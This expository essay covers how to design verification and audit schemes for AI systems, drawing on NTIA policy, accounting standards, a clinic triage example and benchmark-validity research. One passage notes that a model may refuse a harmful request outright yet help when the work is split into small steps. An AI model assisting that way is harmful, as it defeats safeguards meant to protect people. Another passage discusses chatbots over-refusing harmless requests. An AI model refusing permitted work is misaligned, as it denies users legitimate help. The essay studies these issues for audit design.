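# Verification Schemes for AI Accountability: What to Measure and How Much Evidence to Collect

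## What a verification scheme is and what must be decided to set one up

In a verification scheme, someone uses evidence to check a stated objective against criteria and reports a conclusion. For example, in the yearly audit of a company's accounts, an accountant examines the records and tells shareholders whether the accounts are reliable. The approval of flight software for an airliner is another example. Governments, companies and researchers are now trying to build such schemes for artificial intelligence (AI), where the objective might be that a hiring program treats men and women alike, or that a medical program picks out the patients who need help first. The person or body that does the checking is called the verifier, and may work inside or outside the organisation being examined.

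Designing a verification scheme involves many decisions, but the value of its result depends largely on what the verifier measures and how much evidence the verifier needs before drawing a conclusion.

### Information, checking and consequences

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how to hold the makers and users of AI systems to account. It wanted measures that would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy" (NTIA, 2023). It received more than 1,440 comments, most of them from individuals. Organisations sent roughly 175, of which about 48% came from industry, 37% from advocacy groups and 15% from research bodies, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*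 (2024).

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published in March 2024, centres on a chain that runs from information through checking to consequences. Developers supply documentation, disclosures and access to the system. Independent evaluators use these to check the system by auditing it or by red-teaming it (attacking it to find its faults). Courts, regulators and customers then act on what the evaluators found.

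A verification scheme sits in the middle of this chain and depends on both ends. A verifier without records or access has little to test, and a developer who loses nothing by failing has little reason to fix anything. NTIA argued similarly that disclosure alone makes nobody accountable, because its effect depends on liability law, regulation and customers' ability to use what they learn. When the information and the checking are good enough, people outside the company gain what NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) calls "justified confidence" that a system works as claimed. NTIA wanted federal agencies to require independent evaluation of high-risk systems, but its *Recommendations* (2024) conceded that the auditing industry was still too immature to cover all of them.

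### A clinic's message sorter

Suppose a clinic receives messages from patients through its website. An AI system reads each message and marks it urgent or non-urgent. Those marked urgent go straight to a nurse, and the rest wait until the next working day. Urgent messages are 5% of all messages.

The system can mark an urgent message as non-urgent, and a patient with chest pain may then wait overnight. It can also mark a routine message as urgent, which wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time. The clinic's managers want to know whether they can rely on the system, and a regulator may one day want to know too.

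### The decisions on EY's list

The accounting firm Ernst & Young was among those who answered the agency's request. Its twelve-page letter of 12 June 2023, *National Telecommunications and Information Administration AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, lists the factors to consider when setting up a verification scheme.

The first thing to decide is who will use the result. An organisation may want a check for its own purposes, such as measuring how efficiently a system runs, or it may need to show a regulator that it complies with a rule. EY adds an intermediate case in which managers evaluate their own controls before an outsider does. The clinic's managers can stop checking when they are satisfied, but a regulator who was not present for the checks will want to see what the verifier did and why it was enough.

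The next decision is the objective, the property or result that the scheme is meant to show has been achieved. EY advises concentrating on the objectives that carry the higher risks, because measuring every objective usually costs too much. For the clinic, that means giving missed urgent messages priority over wasted nursing time.

Criteria are the written tests or thresholds that decide whether the objective has been met. EY wants them to be relevant, neutral, measurable, complete and understandable, and accepts that the organisation itself, an independent body or a government may write them. Who writes them matters. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes checking whether a system performs as its maker claims from checking it against criteria independent of those claims. Checking claims more readily gives a yes-or-no answer, and American consumer-protection law already offers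 remedies for false ones. But a maker can pass such a check by claiming very little. If the vendor of the clinic's system promises only that it "supports" the nurses, a verifier could confirm the promise without learning anything about patients left waiting.

A verifier can present its conclusion as a schedule of results or as a formal statement. A schedule lists results such as "The system missed 3 of the 400 urgent messages tested", and readers must judge whether they are good enough. A formal statement such as "The system misses no more than 1 urgent message in 100" is about messages nobody tested, and the verifier is answerable if it proves wrong. NTIA reported that one commenter thought AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions because auditors might be liable for false assurance. Where no agreed standard exists and the verifier has to weigh many factors, the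 agency considered it critical to disclose the audit's scope and method.

Formality is a separate choice. A verifier can follow the organisation's own procedure, standards from a professional body, or government standards. PwC, another large accounting firm, objected to using the word "audit" without accepted standards, because readers then cannot tell how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings provide. A footnote in NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) records this objection and similar ones from other commenters.

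EY also says the verifier needs competence, capability, objectivity and independence, plus any licence the law requires. The evaluators who know the most about a system may not be the most independent. In 2024 NTIA found that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, but doubted that internal evaluations would be enough, because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Requiring companies to publish their internal findings might not help, since some commenters expected staff to look less hard for problems they would have to disclose.

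Three examples in EY's letter show how widely schemes can differ. A company unsure whether its staff follow its development process sends in an ad hoc team of its best people, who report to the head of AI development. Another company hires an academic to judge whether its AI system uses an appropriate model. A third wants to reassure its business partners, so it hires a certified public accountant to give a formal opinion on its controls. Accountants would probably not call the ad hoc team's work assurance. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists five elements that every assurance engagement must have: three separate parties, a subject suitable for checking, suitable criteria, enough evidence of the right kind, and a written report. The ad hoc team reports to the person whose department it examined, so one of the three parties is missing. EY's broader notion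 is more useful for AI, where much of the checking happens inside the developer, provided that readers know which kind of check was done.

The letter has only one line on the amount of evidence and gives no guidance about it. Yet EY's own web summary, *Comment Letter*, names only three of the factors: the intended use, the objective, and the amount of evidence.

EY has a commercial interest here because it sells audits and advice. In its letter, it describes itself as a leader in audit and other attest services, and one of its examples is a job for a certified public accountant. It also judged AI governance, meaning a company's policies and controls, to be the part of the field most ready for measurement, and that is the part most like the work accountants already do. This doesn't make EY's list wrong. Nothing on it requires the verifier to be an accountant, and Consumer Reports (2023), a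 consumer advocacy group, also told the agency that external audits are necessary and internal ones are only a first step. Consumer Reports went further than EY in wanting an enforcement regime tied to clear legal standards.

Pressure on fees can also lead an audit team to test less. Audit firms' profits depend on the gap between the fee and the cost of gathering evidence, as the international standard-setter IAASB observes in its framework for audit quality. A firm may therefore want many audits but have a reason to gather little evidence in each.

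### The vocabulary of a check

Suppose the clinic adopts this criterion: of all urgent messages, the system may mark no more than 1 in 100 as non-urgent.

The *population* is the whole set of cases, records or uses that the verifier wants to draw a conclusion about. Here it is the urgent messages, including those that patients have yet to send. Choosing the wrong population can ruin even a thorough check. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB (the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies), gives the example of an auditor looking for entries that a company left out of its books. The auditor cannot find them by sampling the entries that are in the books. Similarly, a verifier who reads only the messages that the clinic's system marked urgent will never find an urgent message that it missed.

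The *tolerable rate* is the highest failure rate at which the verifier would still say the objective is met. The clinic has set it at 1%. The clinic had to decide this based on how many missed messages it can accept, because testing cannot determine what is acceptable.

*Confidence* is how often the testing method would catch a system whose failure rate is above the tolerable rate. At 95% confidence, a verifier who tested many systems that were all above that rate would catch at least 95 in every 100 of them. The chance that a particular system is good also depends on how common good systems were to begin with, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the system is good, though people often read it that way.

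A verifier who tests only some of the cases can go wrong in two ways. *False acceptance* is passing a system that does not meet the criteria, and *false rejection* is failing one that does. Auditors call these incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection, and the PCAOB treats them differently. An auditor who wrongly suspects an error will ordinarily do more work and find that the accounts were right, but one who wrongly accepts the accounts has no such prompt to look again. Similarly, false rejection at the clinic means that nurses read every message themselves for a while longer, whereas false acceptance leaves some patients waiting overnight without anyone knowing.

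Neither term covers mistakes in judging individual cases. If the system misses an early sign of sepsis and the nurse who labels the test messages misses it too, she will count the system's error as a correct answer. PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and notes that it would remain even if an auditor examined every item.

### Why the objective and the evidence depend on each other

A verifier needs an objective that determines whether each message passes or fails, so that they can add up the results. If the clinic's objective were simply that the system is "safe", the verifier could read ten thousand messages and still not know which ones passed. EY also found safety, fairness, transparency and robustness too subjective on their own for an objective assessment. Accountants require a suitable subject to be consistently measurable against the criteria and open to procedures for gathering evidence,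 according to ICAEW's *The five elements*.

A verification scheme needs a threshold as well as a way of measuring. Some technical standards explain how to measure a risk but leave open how much of it is too much. That keeps them usable as technology changes, but NTIA warned that the public cannot then assume that a company following the standard has managed its risks acceptably. The clinic could measure its rate of missed messages precisely, but it could not tell whether that rate was acceptable until someone chose the 1% threshold.

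A stricter threshold requires more evidence. Suppose the verifier tests 100 urgent messages. If the clinic tolerated misses in 10% of cases and the system missed 20%, the test would find about 20 misses, enough to reveal the problem. Now suppose the clinic tolerated only 1 miss in 1,000 and the system missed 2 in 1,000, again twice the limit. About four times out of five, the test would find no misses, and the verifier would see a perfect record from a system that fails the criterion. Higher confidence also requires more cases, and the verifier must review more messages when the relevant ones are rare. A nurse who rereads 1,000 messages picked at random will find only about 50 urgent ones, and only those bear on the objective.

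The amount of evidence a clinic can afford also limits what it can claim. If it can pay a nurse to reread only a few hundred messages, it cannot establish by counting alone that the system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. It must find more money, accept a looser claim or look for another kind of evidence. PCAOB justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion might do. Where that reasoning fails, the auditor must examine all the data. The clinic cannot do this, because its claim also covers messages that patients have not yet sent.

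So the designer has to choose the objective and the evidence together. Legislators sometimes make part of this choice, as California's did with its 2026 audit laws, but the designer and the verifier usually make most of it.

### What three older fields contribute

Financial auditors have the longest experience of drawing conclusions about a large population from a small part of it. They have written rules for choosing samples, for deciding how large an error would matter to a reader of the accounts (materiality), and for giving conclusions of different strengths. One body sets the accounting rules, independent professionals audit companies, and a board under government oversight inspects and disciplines the auditors. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) suggests a similar oversight board as one idea for AI. The agency judged the financial assurance system relatively effective, though it has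 critics.

Some failures, such as a reactor accident or the loss of an aircraft, are too rare for any test programme to observe many of them, so safety engineers combine tests with analysis of how the design could fail. They often present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Software certification links the depth of testing to the harm a fault could do. Aviation authorities expect far more thorough testing of code that could bring down an aircraft than of code whose failure would only inconvenience the crew. For the most critical code, they also expect evidence of how much of the program the tests exercised.

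## From a broad goal to something that can be measured

The clinic's managers would probably begin by asking whether the message sorter is safe. EY (2023) advised designers to translate words like "safe" into requirements before anyone starts checking. The word "transparency" alone can mean several things. EY's *AI assessments*, a 2025 paper written with the accountancy body ACCA, notes that the UK's data protection regulator lists six main types of explanation for a decision made with AI.

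### Six choices that turn "safe" into a claim

The managers first name the harm, which is that a patient with an urgent problem waits overnight. This leaves out other harms, such as a leak of patients' messages, so a verifier who confirms the finished claim learns nothing about them.

Then they specify the system. The sorter consists of a model, the vendor's instructions to it, the score above which it marks a message urgent, and the software that feeds it messages. The vendor can change any of these and keep the same product name, so they have to state the version and its settings in the claim, such as version 3.1 as the clinic installed it on 1 January.

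The population is the urgent messages that patients send through the website. Two nurses may disagree about which messages are urgent, so the managers need a rule. They might have two nurses read each test message separately, using the clinic's triage guidelines, and have a doctor settle any disagreement. They must also decide which patients to include. If the system handles Spanish badly and the managers leave out messages in Spanish, the claim can be true even though Spanish-speaking patients with urgent messages are left waiting.

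The managers should measure the share of urgent messages that the system marks non-urgent. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the system sorts correctly, would be a bad measure here because only 5% of messages are urgent. A system that marks everything non-urgent would be 95% accurate and miss every patient in danger. Even a system with 99% accuracy could miss 20% of urgent messages, because it would make 10 errors in 1,000 messages and all 10 could fall among the 50 urgent ones.

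A threshold is easier to choose when the percentage is converted into a number of patients. If the clinic receives 1,000 messages a week and 50 of them are urgent, a system that misses 1% of the urgent ones fails one patient every two weeks, or about 26 a year. The managers may think that is too many, but they may also find that the nurses missed more when they sorted the messages by hand.

The time period affects how strict the limit is. In a week with 50 urgent messages, one miss is 2%, so a weekly limit of 1% would forbid any misses. Over six months, the same limit allows 13 misses in 1,300 urgent messages, and all 13 could come in one week after an update. The managers choose six months and agree that the claim lapses if the vendor changes the system.

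The full claim is now that from 1 January to 30 June, version 3.1 of the sorter, with the clinic's settings, marks as non-urgent at most 1% of the urgent messages that patients send through the website. For short, the system marks at most 1% of urgent messages as non-urgent.

Making "fair" measurable involves the same choices, but the measure is harder to pick. Suppose 10% of older patients' messages are urgent and 4% of younger patients' messages are. A perfect sorter would mark exactly those shares urgent. It passes if fairness means missing the same share of urgent messages in each group, but fails if fairness means marking the same share of each group's messages urgent, even though it made no mistakes. New York City's audits of hiring tools can use the second kind of measure, comparing the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. Testing can't show which definition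 is right. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) notes that experts still disagree about how to compute fairness, so whoever writes the criteria has to choose.

### What different objectives can establish

The managers wrote this claim for their own purposes. A verifier could instead check the vendor's own claims, but that would show only whether the vendor kept its promises, which might be modest. Some commenters still preferred this approach, including Trail of Bits, a security firm, which told NTIA that audits should test verifiable claims rather than accepted benchmarks. PwC suggested a combination in which a company's managers state that they comply with a recognised standard and an outsider checks the statement. This prevents the vendor from writing its own lenient criteria, although it may still look for a lenient standard.

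External criteria can show whether a system is good enough for someone other than its maker. They can cover only accuracy or unlawful discrimination, or extend to how the company manages every risk it has identified. NTIA concluded that where no accepted standard exists yet, evaluators have to earn trust through the quality of their own criteria and methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors of the most advanced AI companies to verify each company's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards.

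EY divides assessments differently, by what the verifier examines. In a governance assessment, the verifier asks whether an organisation has suitable policies, processes and people to manage its AI system. At the clinic, the verifier might find that a named doctor reviews all known misses once a month. This shows that someone is in a position to notice problems, but the miss rate remains unknown.

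A conformity assessment checks compliance with a law, regulation or standard, so a pass is only as useful as the rule being applied. The clinic could obey every privacy law and still leave patients with chest pain waiting. A performance assessment measures how well the system does its job. Only this kind could confirm the clinic's 1% claim, though it would not show whether anyone will test the system again after the next update. The three kinds overlap. For example, a verifier who checks a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is assessing both governance and conformity.

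Researchers often draw a simpler line between process (how people built and run a system) and outcome (what the system does). *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assessment that covers both. The assessor interviews people involved with the system, including leaders, developers, end-users and affected communities, and examines the data, models and experimental results. The assessor then grades the work against a table of best practices. The team tried the assessment on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on a tool that a public agency used to allocate housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They reported early evidence that the assessment was usable and that it identified problems specific to each system. They did not test whether a better process causes better outcomes, which they said would take long studies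 across many fields. Until someone does those studies, a verifier who finds a good process has some reason to expect good outcomes but has not measured them.

### Testing the criteria

Accountants use five standard tests for criteria. IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, the 2013 standard for audits of things other than accounts, defines each test, and EY's list of desirable qualities closely follows them. The table applies the tests to a weak criterion and to the clinic's criterion.

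| Test | "The system handles urgent messages appropriately" | "The system marks at most 1% of urgent messages non-urgent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant: the result helps its users decide | Barely. A pass does not tell managers how many patients wait | Yes. Managers can compare the result with the nurses' own record |
| Complete: it omits nothing likely to change their decision | Impossible to tell | No. It leaves out false alarms |
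| Reliable: different verifiers reach similar results | No. Each verifier has an idea of what is appropriate | Yes, if all use the same rule for "urgent" |
| Neutral: the result is free from bias | No. The vendor can defend almost any result | Yes, if people independent of the vendor label the messages |
| Understandable: users can grasp the result | Readers will take it in different ways | Yes, though some may read it as 1% of all messages |

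A system that marks every message urgent would meet the strong criterion, because it never misses an urgent one, but the nurses would have to read everything again. The clinic needs a second criterion, such as marking at most 10% of routine messages urgent. In 1,000 messages, 50 of them urgent, that allows up to 95 false alarms.

Chatbot developers faced the same problem. A chatbot that refuses every request will refuse all the dangerous ones, so researchers built separate tests for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared many such tests and found that models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal. A scheme that used only one of these criteria would reward developers for doing badly on the other.

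A verifier cannot make up for a vague objective by offering a weaker conclusion. Accountants offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, of which limited is the weaker. Under the IAASB's standard, a subject that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is unsuitable for limited assurance too. The standard also rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria.

Lam and colleagues built an audit method, the criterion audit, around this idea. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets a law or standard by checking it against a public list of conditions, all of which it must satisfy. The auditor must be able to reach an unambiguous opinion on each condition from obtainable evidence. The auditor then publishes whether the system met each condition and the overall result. The auditor may test the system directly or check evidence from the company's own tests. Direct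 testing guards better against rubber-stamping, while checking the company's evidence is cheaper when there are many systems to audit.

To show how to derive criteria from a law, the team wrote 14 criteria for New York City's rules. Eight concern bias statistics, three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. The law explicitly required only the statistics. The team added the other six because they judged that numbers alone give too narrow a view of bias.

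The 14 criteria vary in quality. One requires the company to disclose a specified ratio for every disadvantaged group, and two auditors would readily agree on whether it had done so. Another requires the company's risk assessment to "demonstrate appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", which on its own resembles the weak criterion in the table. The team wrote more detailed sub-criteria to guide auditors, but still expected auditors to rely on expert judgment. The team has used the method in paid audits, so it knows the practical difficulties and has an interest in the method's adoption.

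### Whether the test measures the right thing

A criterion can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the vendor tests its sorter on messages that its staff wrote in tidy sentences, beginning with the main symptom. Real patients may mention chest pain in the last line of a request for a repeat prescription. The vendor could calculate an exact miss rate on its test messages, but that rate would be a poor estimate of the miss rate for the clinic's patients.

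Psychologists worked on this problem long before AI researchers did, because traits such as personality can't be observed directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The same question applies to the nurses' labels, which stand in for medical need. The clinic could check the labels by following up patients whose messages the nurses had labelled routine. If many of these patients were in hospital two days later, the 1% claim would be about agreement with nurses, and the clinic could infer much less from it about danger.

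For general-purpose language models, verifiers often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well researchers had designed them. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. They used a keyword search and then a small language model to narrow these to 522, which 29 experts read, keeping 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its creators' conclusions.

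Almost every paper had at least one weakness, and definitions were a common problem. Although 78.2% of the papers defined what they were meant to measure, 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only questions from readily available data. Relying on such data can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that suit mental arithmetic, so a good score on it does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

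Only 16.0% of the reviewed papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because most papers had a single main reviewer, and where two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which a verifier may well encounter.

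Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by their design, while Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and looked at the scores. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other, and scores on either should agree less with scores on benchmarks for something else. After dropping eight benchmarks with technical problems, the researchers found that those for reasoning or knowledge mostly agreed with others of the same kind, but those for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often did not. In many pairs, a model's rank on one benchmark was almost unrelated to its rank on the other.

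BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, shows how this can happen. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model with a prejudice about men might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The researchers found that models' ranks on BBQ accuracy followed their ranks on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their ranks on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a better result may mean only that the model reasons better.

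Weak agreement does not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because "bias" may name several different things, as the researchers point out. They also did not separate out general ability, which affects scores on many benchmarks at once. Either way, a verifier cannot adopt "passes a bias benchmark" as a criterion without saying which bias it means and showing that the benchmark detects it.

### The pull towards what is easy to measure

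Valid measurement is difficult, so designers are tempted to measure something easier. EY considers governance the most measurable part of AI, so it may be a sensible place to start. But a verifier might end up inspecting policies and meeting minutes while the system goes on missing patients' urgent messages. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, warn that it is easy to audit what is most legible instead of what matters most to risk, often without intending to.

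EY's defenders can reply that evidence about process covers things that tests miss. A record of how staff handled earlier updates can show whether the clinic will notice when the vendor installs version 3.2, which a test of version 3.1 cannot do. Brundage and colleagues themselves want auditors to study governance, partly because knowing who wrote a document, and under what incentives, helps an auditor judge how much to trust it.

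Process evidence can also show that a test uses the wrong measure. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages. If a risk assessment found that recruiters mostly contact people on the first page, an auditor would know to check whether the company's bias statistics account for the page on which candidates appear. Without that finding, the auditor might accept statistics that leave it out.

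The reply is a convincing argument for adding process evidence, but not for replacing outcome evidence with it, because nobody has established how far good process leads to good outcomes. The clinic can count its missed messages, so it should, even if its policies are well documented. For harms that are too rare or too distant to count, verifiers may have to rely more on process evidence.

### How a true finding can mislead

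Suppose a verifier confirms the 1% claim, and the vendor then advertises itself as an independently verified company. The finding is true, but it covers only one version of one product at one clinic. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part or a simplified version. They describe four ways it can happen at companies that develop advanced AI.

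The first is to audit the most visible or best-behaved system. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The riskiest may be one the auditor never saw. The IAASB warns of a similar problem in accounting, where a company asks for a report on its environmentally successful programmes when it has more significant ones with worse results.

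Configuration drift happens when a system's settings change after an audit. A company can keep the same model but relax a filter, connect a new tool or change the instructions, so that people are no longer using the system that was audited. At the clinic, raising the score at which the system marks a message urgent would invalidate the 1% finding.

A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with it when a program splits the work into many small steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model would be worrying by itself. In both cases, testing only the model leads to the wrong conclusion about the system.

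Lastly, a company may protect its public service well but its internal systems badly. Anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should focus on the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and its decision-making. Their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how thorough an audit is, cover more of the company at the higher levels. But "the company manages its risks well" is as broad a goal as "the sorter is safe", and someone again has to turn it into criteria. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for combining the evidence into an overall assessment of a company's risk, and call for research on one.

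Meanwhile, a verifier can help readers see how far a report's findings apply by naming the version, the settings, the clinic and the dates. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to list the assumptions under which their findings represent the company, and to withdraw findings automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

### Who chooses the objective

The people who choose the harm, the measure and the threshold have interests of their own. IAASB tells verifiers to presume that criteria are suitable if they meet the users' needs and come from either the law or a recognised expert body with an open process. This presumption does not cover criteria that a company writes for one engagement. Lam and colleagues mention the concern that companies will capture the bodies that write official standards. They also describe opinion shopping, in which companies look for the auditor most likely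 to pass them, and auditors make their audits easier in order to win work.

According to IAASB, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if its intended users, the people who will rely on the report, helped to select the criteria. At the clinic, these are the managers and perhaps a regulator. The patients bear the harm but may never see the report. NTIA's 2023 request for comment went further, according to the law firm's summary in Wiley Connect's *NTIA Seeks Comment on AI Accountability*. The agency thought the most useful audits might check whether developers had meaningfully consulted the people a system affects, and whether using the technology at all was a well-considered choice.

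Many respondents told NTIA that evaluations must include the views of marginalised communities. One pointed to environmental impact assessments, whose rules require public participation from the start. Participation is useful in practice because affected people may know of harms that the designers left out. A patient who writes in a second language, for example, could have warned the clinic about leaving out Spanish messages. It is also fairer to give patients a say in how many misses the clinic tolerates, because tolerating more saves nursing time but the patients bear the risk.

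Participation takes effort, and research that NTIA cites found that companies had difficulty recruiting users for audits. Not every decision needs participation. Patients are well placed to say which harms matter to them and whether one missed urgent message every two weeks is acceptable, but they have no special knowledge of how many messages a verifier should test.

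## How financial auditors decide how much evidence is enough

Financial auditors follow steps set by their standards to decide how many records to check each year. The auditor first decides how large an error would matter, then assesses where errors are likely, chooses procedures, tests a sample, evaluates any errors and reports a conclusion.

A wholesaler's books might show that customers owe it $10 million on about 4,000 unpaid invoices. The auditor mainly worries that the company has exaggerated or invented some of these debts. To check an invoice, the auditor can ask the customer whether it owes the money or look for a later payment.

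### How large an error matters

An error is material if it would change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. American auditors use the Supreme Court's test, which is whether a reasonable investor would probably have thought that a fact significantly altered the "total mix" of information. Auditors need a number to plan a sample, so the PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires them to express materiality as a specified amount of money. The wholesaler's auditor sets it at $400,000.

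The auditor then sets a lower limit for each account, called tolerable misstatement. It has to be lower because errors too small to matter separately can add up, and because some will escape detection. For the customers' debts, the auditor chooses $300,000. Auditors who follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) do much the same. ISA 320, on materiality, defines a reduced figure called performance materiality. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British regulator's version of the international sampling standard, describes tolerable misstatement as that figure applied to a particular sample.

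Some errors matter at much smaller amounts. An investor might ignore a $50,000 mistake in the postage bill but not a hidden $50,000 payment to a director's brother. The auditor sets a separate, lower materiality level for any part of the accounts where a smaller error would influence investors.

### Where errors are likely

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material error. Auditors often break it down like this:

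audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material error before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. PCAOB's *AS 1101* explains that inherent and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can lower detection risk by doing more or better work.

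The wholesaler's auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. The auditor first assumes the worst and sets both inherent and control risk at 100%, so detection risk must be 5%. If tests then show that the company's controls would stop about half of all material errors, control risk falls to 50%. The auditor can now accept a detection risk of 10%, because 100% × 50% × 10% is still 5%.

The formula is less exact than it looks. *AS 1101* says only that audit risk is "a function of" its parts, without specifying multiplication. The PCAOB's sampling standard includes a version of the multiplication but warns that it leaves out some important factors. Multiplying also treats the risks as independent, and they may not be. For example, a sales manager who invents customers may also be the person who approves new ones.

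With an audit risk of 5%, more than 5% of approved accounts can be wrong. If 500 of 1,000 companies have a material error that their controls let through, and detection risk is 10%, the auditors miss 50 errors, which is 5% of all the companies. If they also approve the 500 sound companies, 50 of the 550 accounts they approve are wrong, or about 9%.

### What counts as evidence

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence (its quantity) from its appropriateness (its relevance and reliability). The international standards use the same two terms. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and less corroboration when the evidence is good. But collecting more poor evidence does not make up for its quality. For example, if a wholesaler's sales manager has vouched for 100 invoices, the auditor gains little by asking the manager about another 900.

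Under PCAOB standards, an auditor can't conclude that a control works just by asking the company's staff. A customer's reply confirming a debt is better evidence because the customer knows about the debt and is independent of the company, and it is better still if the auditor gets it directly. Watching staff at work helps, but it covers only that moment, and people may be more careful when watched. Before relying on the company's list of unpaid invoices, the auditor has to test whether the list is accurate and complete, or test the controls over it.

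The tidy test messages that the vendor's staff wrote for the clinic's sorter would be evidence of the wrong kind, however many there were.

An auditor can examine every item, pick particular items or take a sample. Examining everything makes sense when there are only a few large items, or when a computer can test every item. Picking suspicious invoices is a good way to find errors, but the auditor cannot project the results to the rest, because the suspicious ones are not typical.

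In August 2026, IAASB (2026) proposed changes to three international auditing standards: ISA 500 on audit evidence, ISA 330 on responding to risks, and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, in which auditors compare figures with what they expect. The changes would strengthen the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable, using general principles rather than rules for particular technologies. IAASB invited comments until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards.

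### Sampling dollars

In monetary unit sampling, the wholesaler's auditor samples individual dollars from the $10 million instead of sampling invoices, then checks the invoice that contains each selected dollar. A $50,000 invoice is fifty times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one, which is useful when the auditor is looking for exaggerated debts.

If debts recorded at $10 million are overstated by $300,000, then 3% of the recorded dollars are false. Each dollar picked at random has a 97% chance of being sound, so the chance that 100 of them are all sound is 0.97^100, or about 5%. If the auditor checks about 100 dollars and finds nothing wrong, they can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the overstatement is less than $300,000. In practice, the auditor might pick every 100,000th dollar from a random starting point and check the invoice that contains it. This covers every invoice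 of $100,000 or more.

The sample size depends on tolerable misstatement as a share of the balance, here 3%, not on the size of the company. A $100 million balance with $3 million of tolerable misstatement would also need about 100 items.

If the auditor has tested the controls and halved the control risk, a detection risk of 10% is enough. The auditor then needs to check only about 77 items, because the chance of drawing 77 correct dollars in a row from a materially misstated account is about 10%. But PCAOB's example of a control test uses 60 items, so testing a control just to avoid checking 23 invoices isn't worthwhile. It is worthwhile when one control protects several accounts, or when each invoice takes a lot of work to check.

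The auditor could reduce the sample further by comparing the debts with sales and past payments. PCAOB gives an example in which such comparisons would miss a material error 30% of the time and controls would miss it 50% of the time. The sample may then have a 33% risk of missing the error, so the auditor would check only about 37 items at the wholesaler. This smaller sample depends heavily on the auditor's judgment of the controls and comparisons. If both were useless, the auditor would miss a $300,000 overstatement about one time in three.

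To find money customers owe that a company left out of its books, the auditor might start from shipping documents and look for goods the company delivered but never recorded as sold.

### When the sample contains an error

Suppose one of the 100 invoices says $2,000 but the customer owes only $1,500. A quarter of the stated amount is false, and the invoice represents a $100,000 slice of the total, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $25,000. This is well below $300,000, but 100 items were only just enough for 95% confidence with no errors, so they aren't enough with one. FRC suggests options such as asking managers to investigate and correct the account, or doing further tests. An auditor who expects a few errors can avoid the problem by planning a larger sample.

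An auditor who finds an error has to find out why it happened. A typing mistake and a forged invoice may misstate the accounts by the same amount, but the forgery casts doubt on other records and on the people who keep them. If several errors come from one branch or one month, the auditor may check everything from that branch or month.

The FRC allows an auditor to treat an error as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error does not affect the rest of the population. A verifier could apply the same rule when a vendor describes an AI system's failure as a one-off.

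### Reasonable and limited assurance

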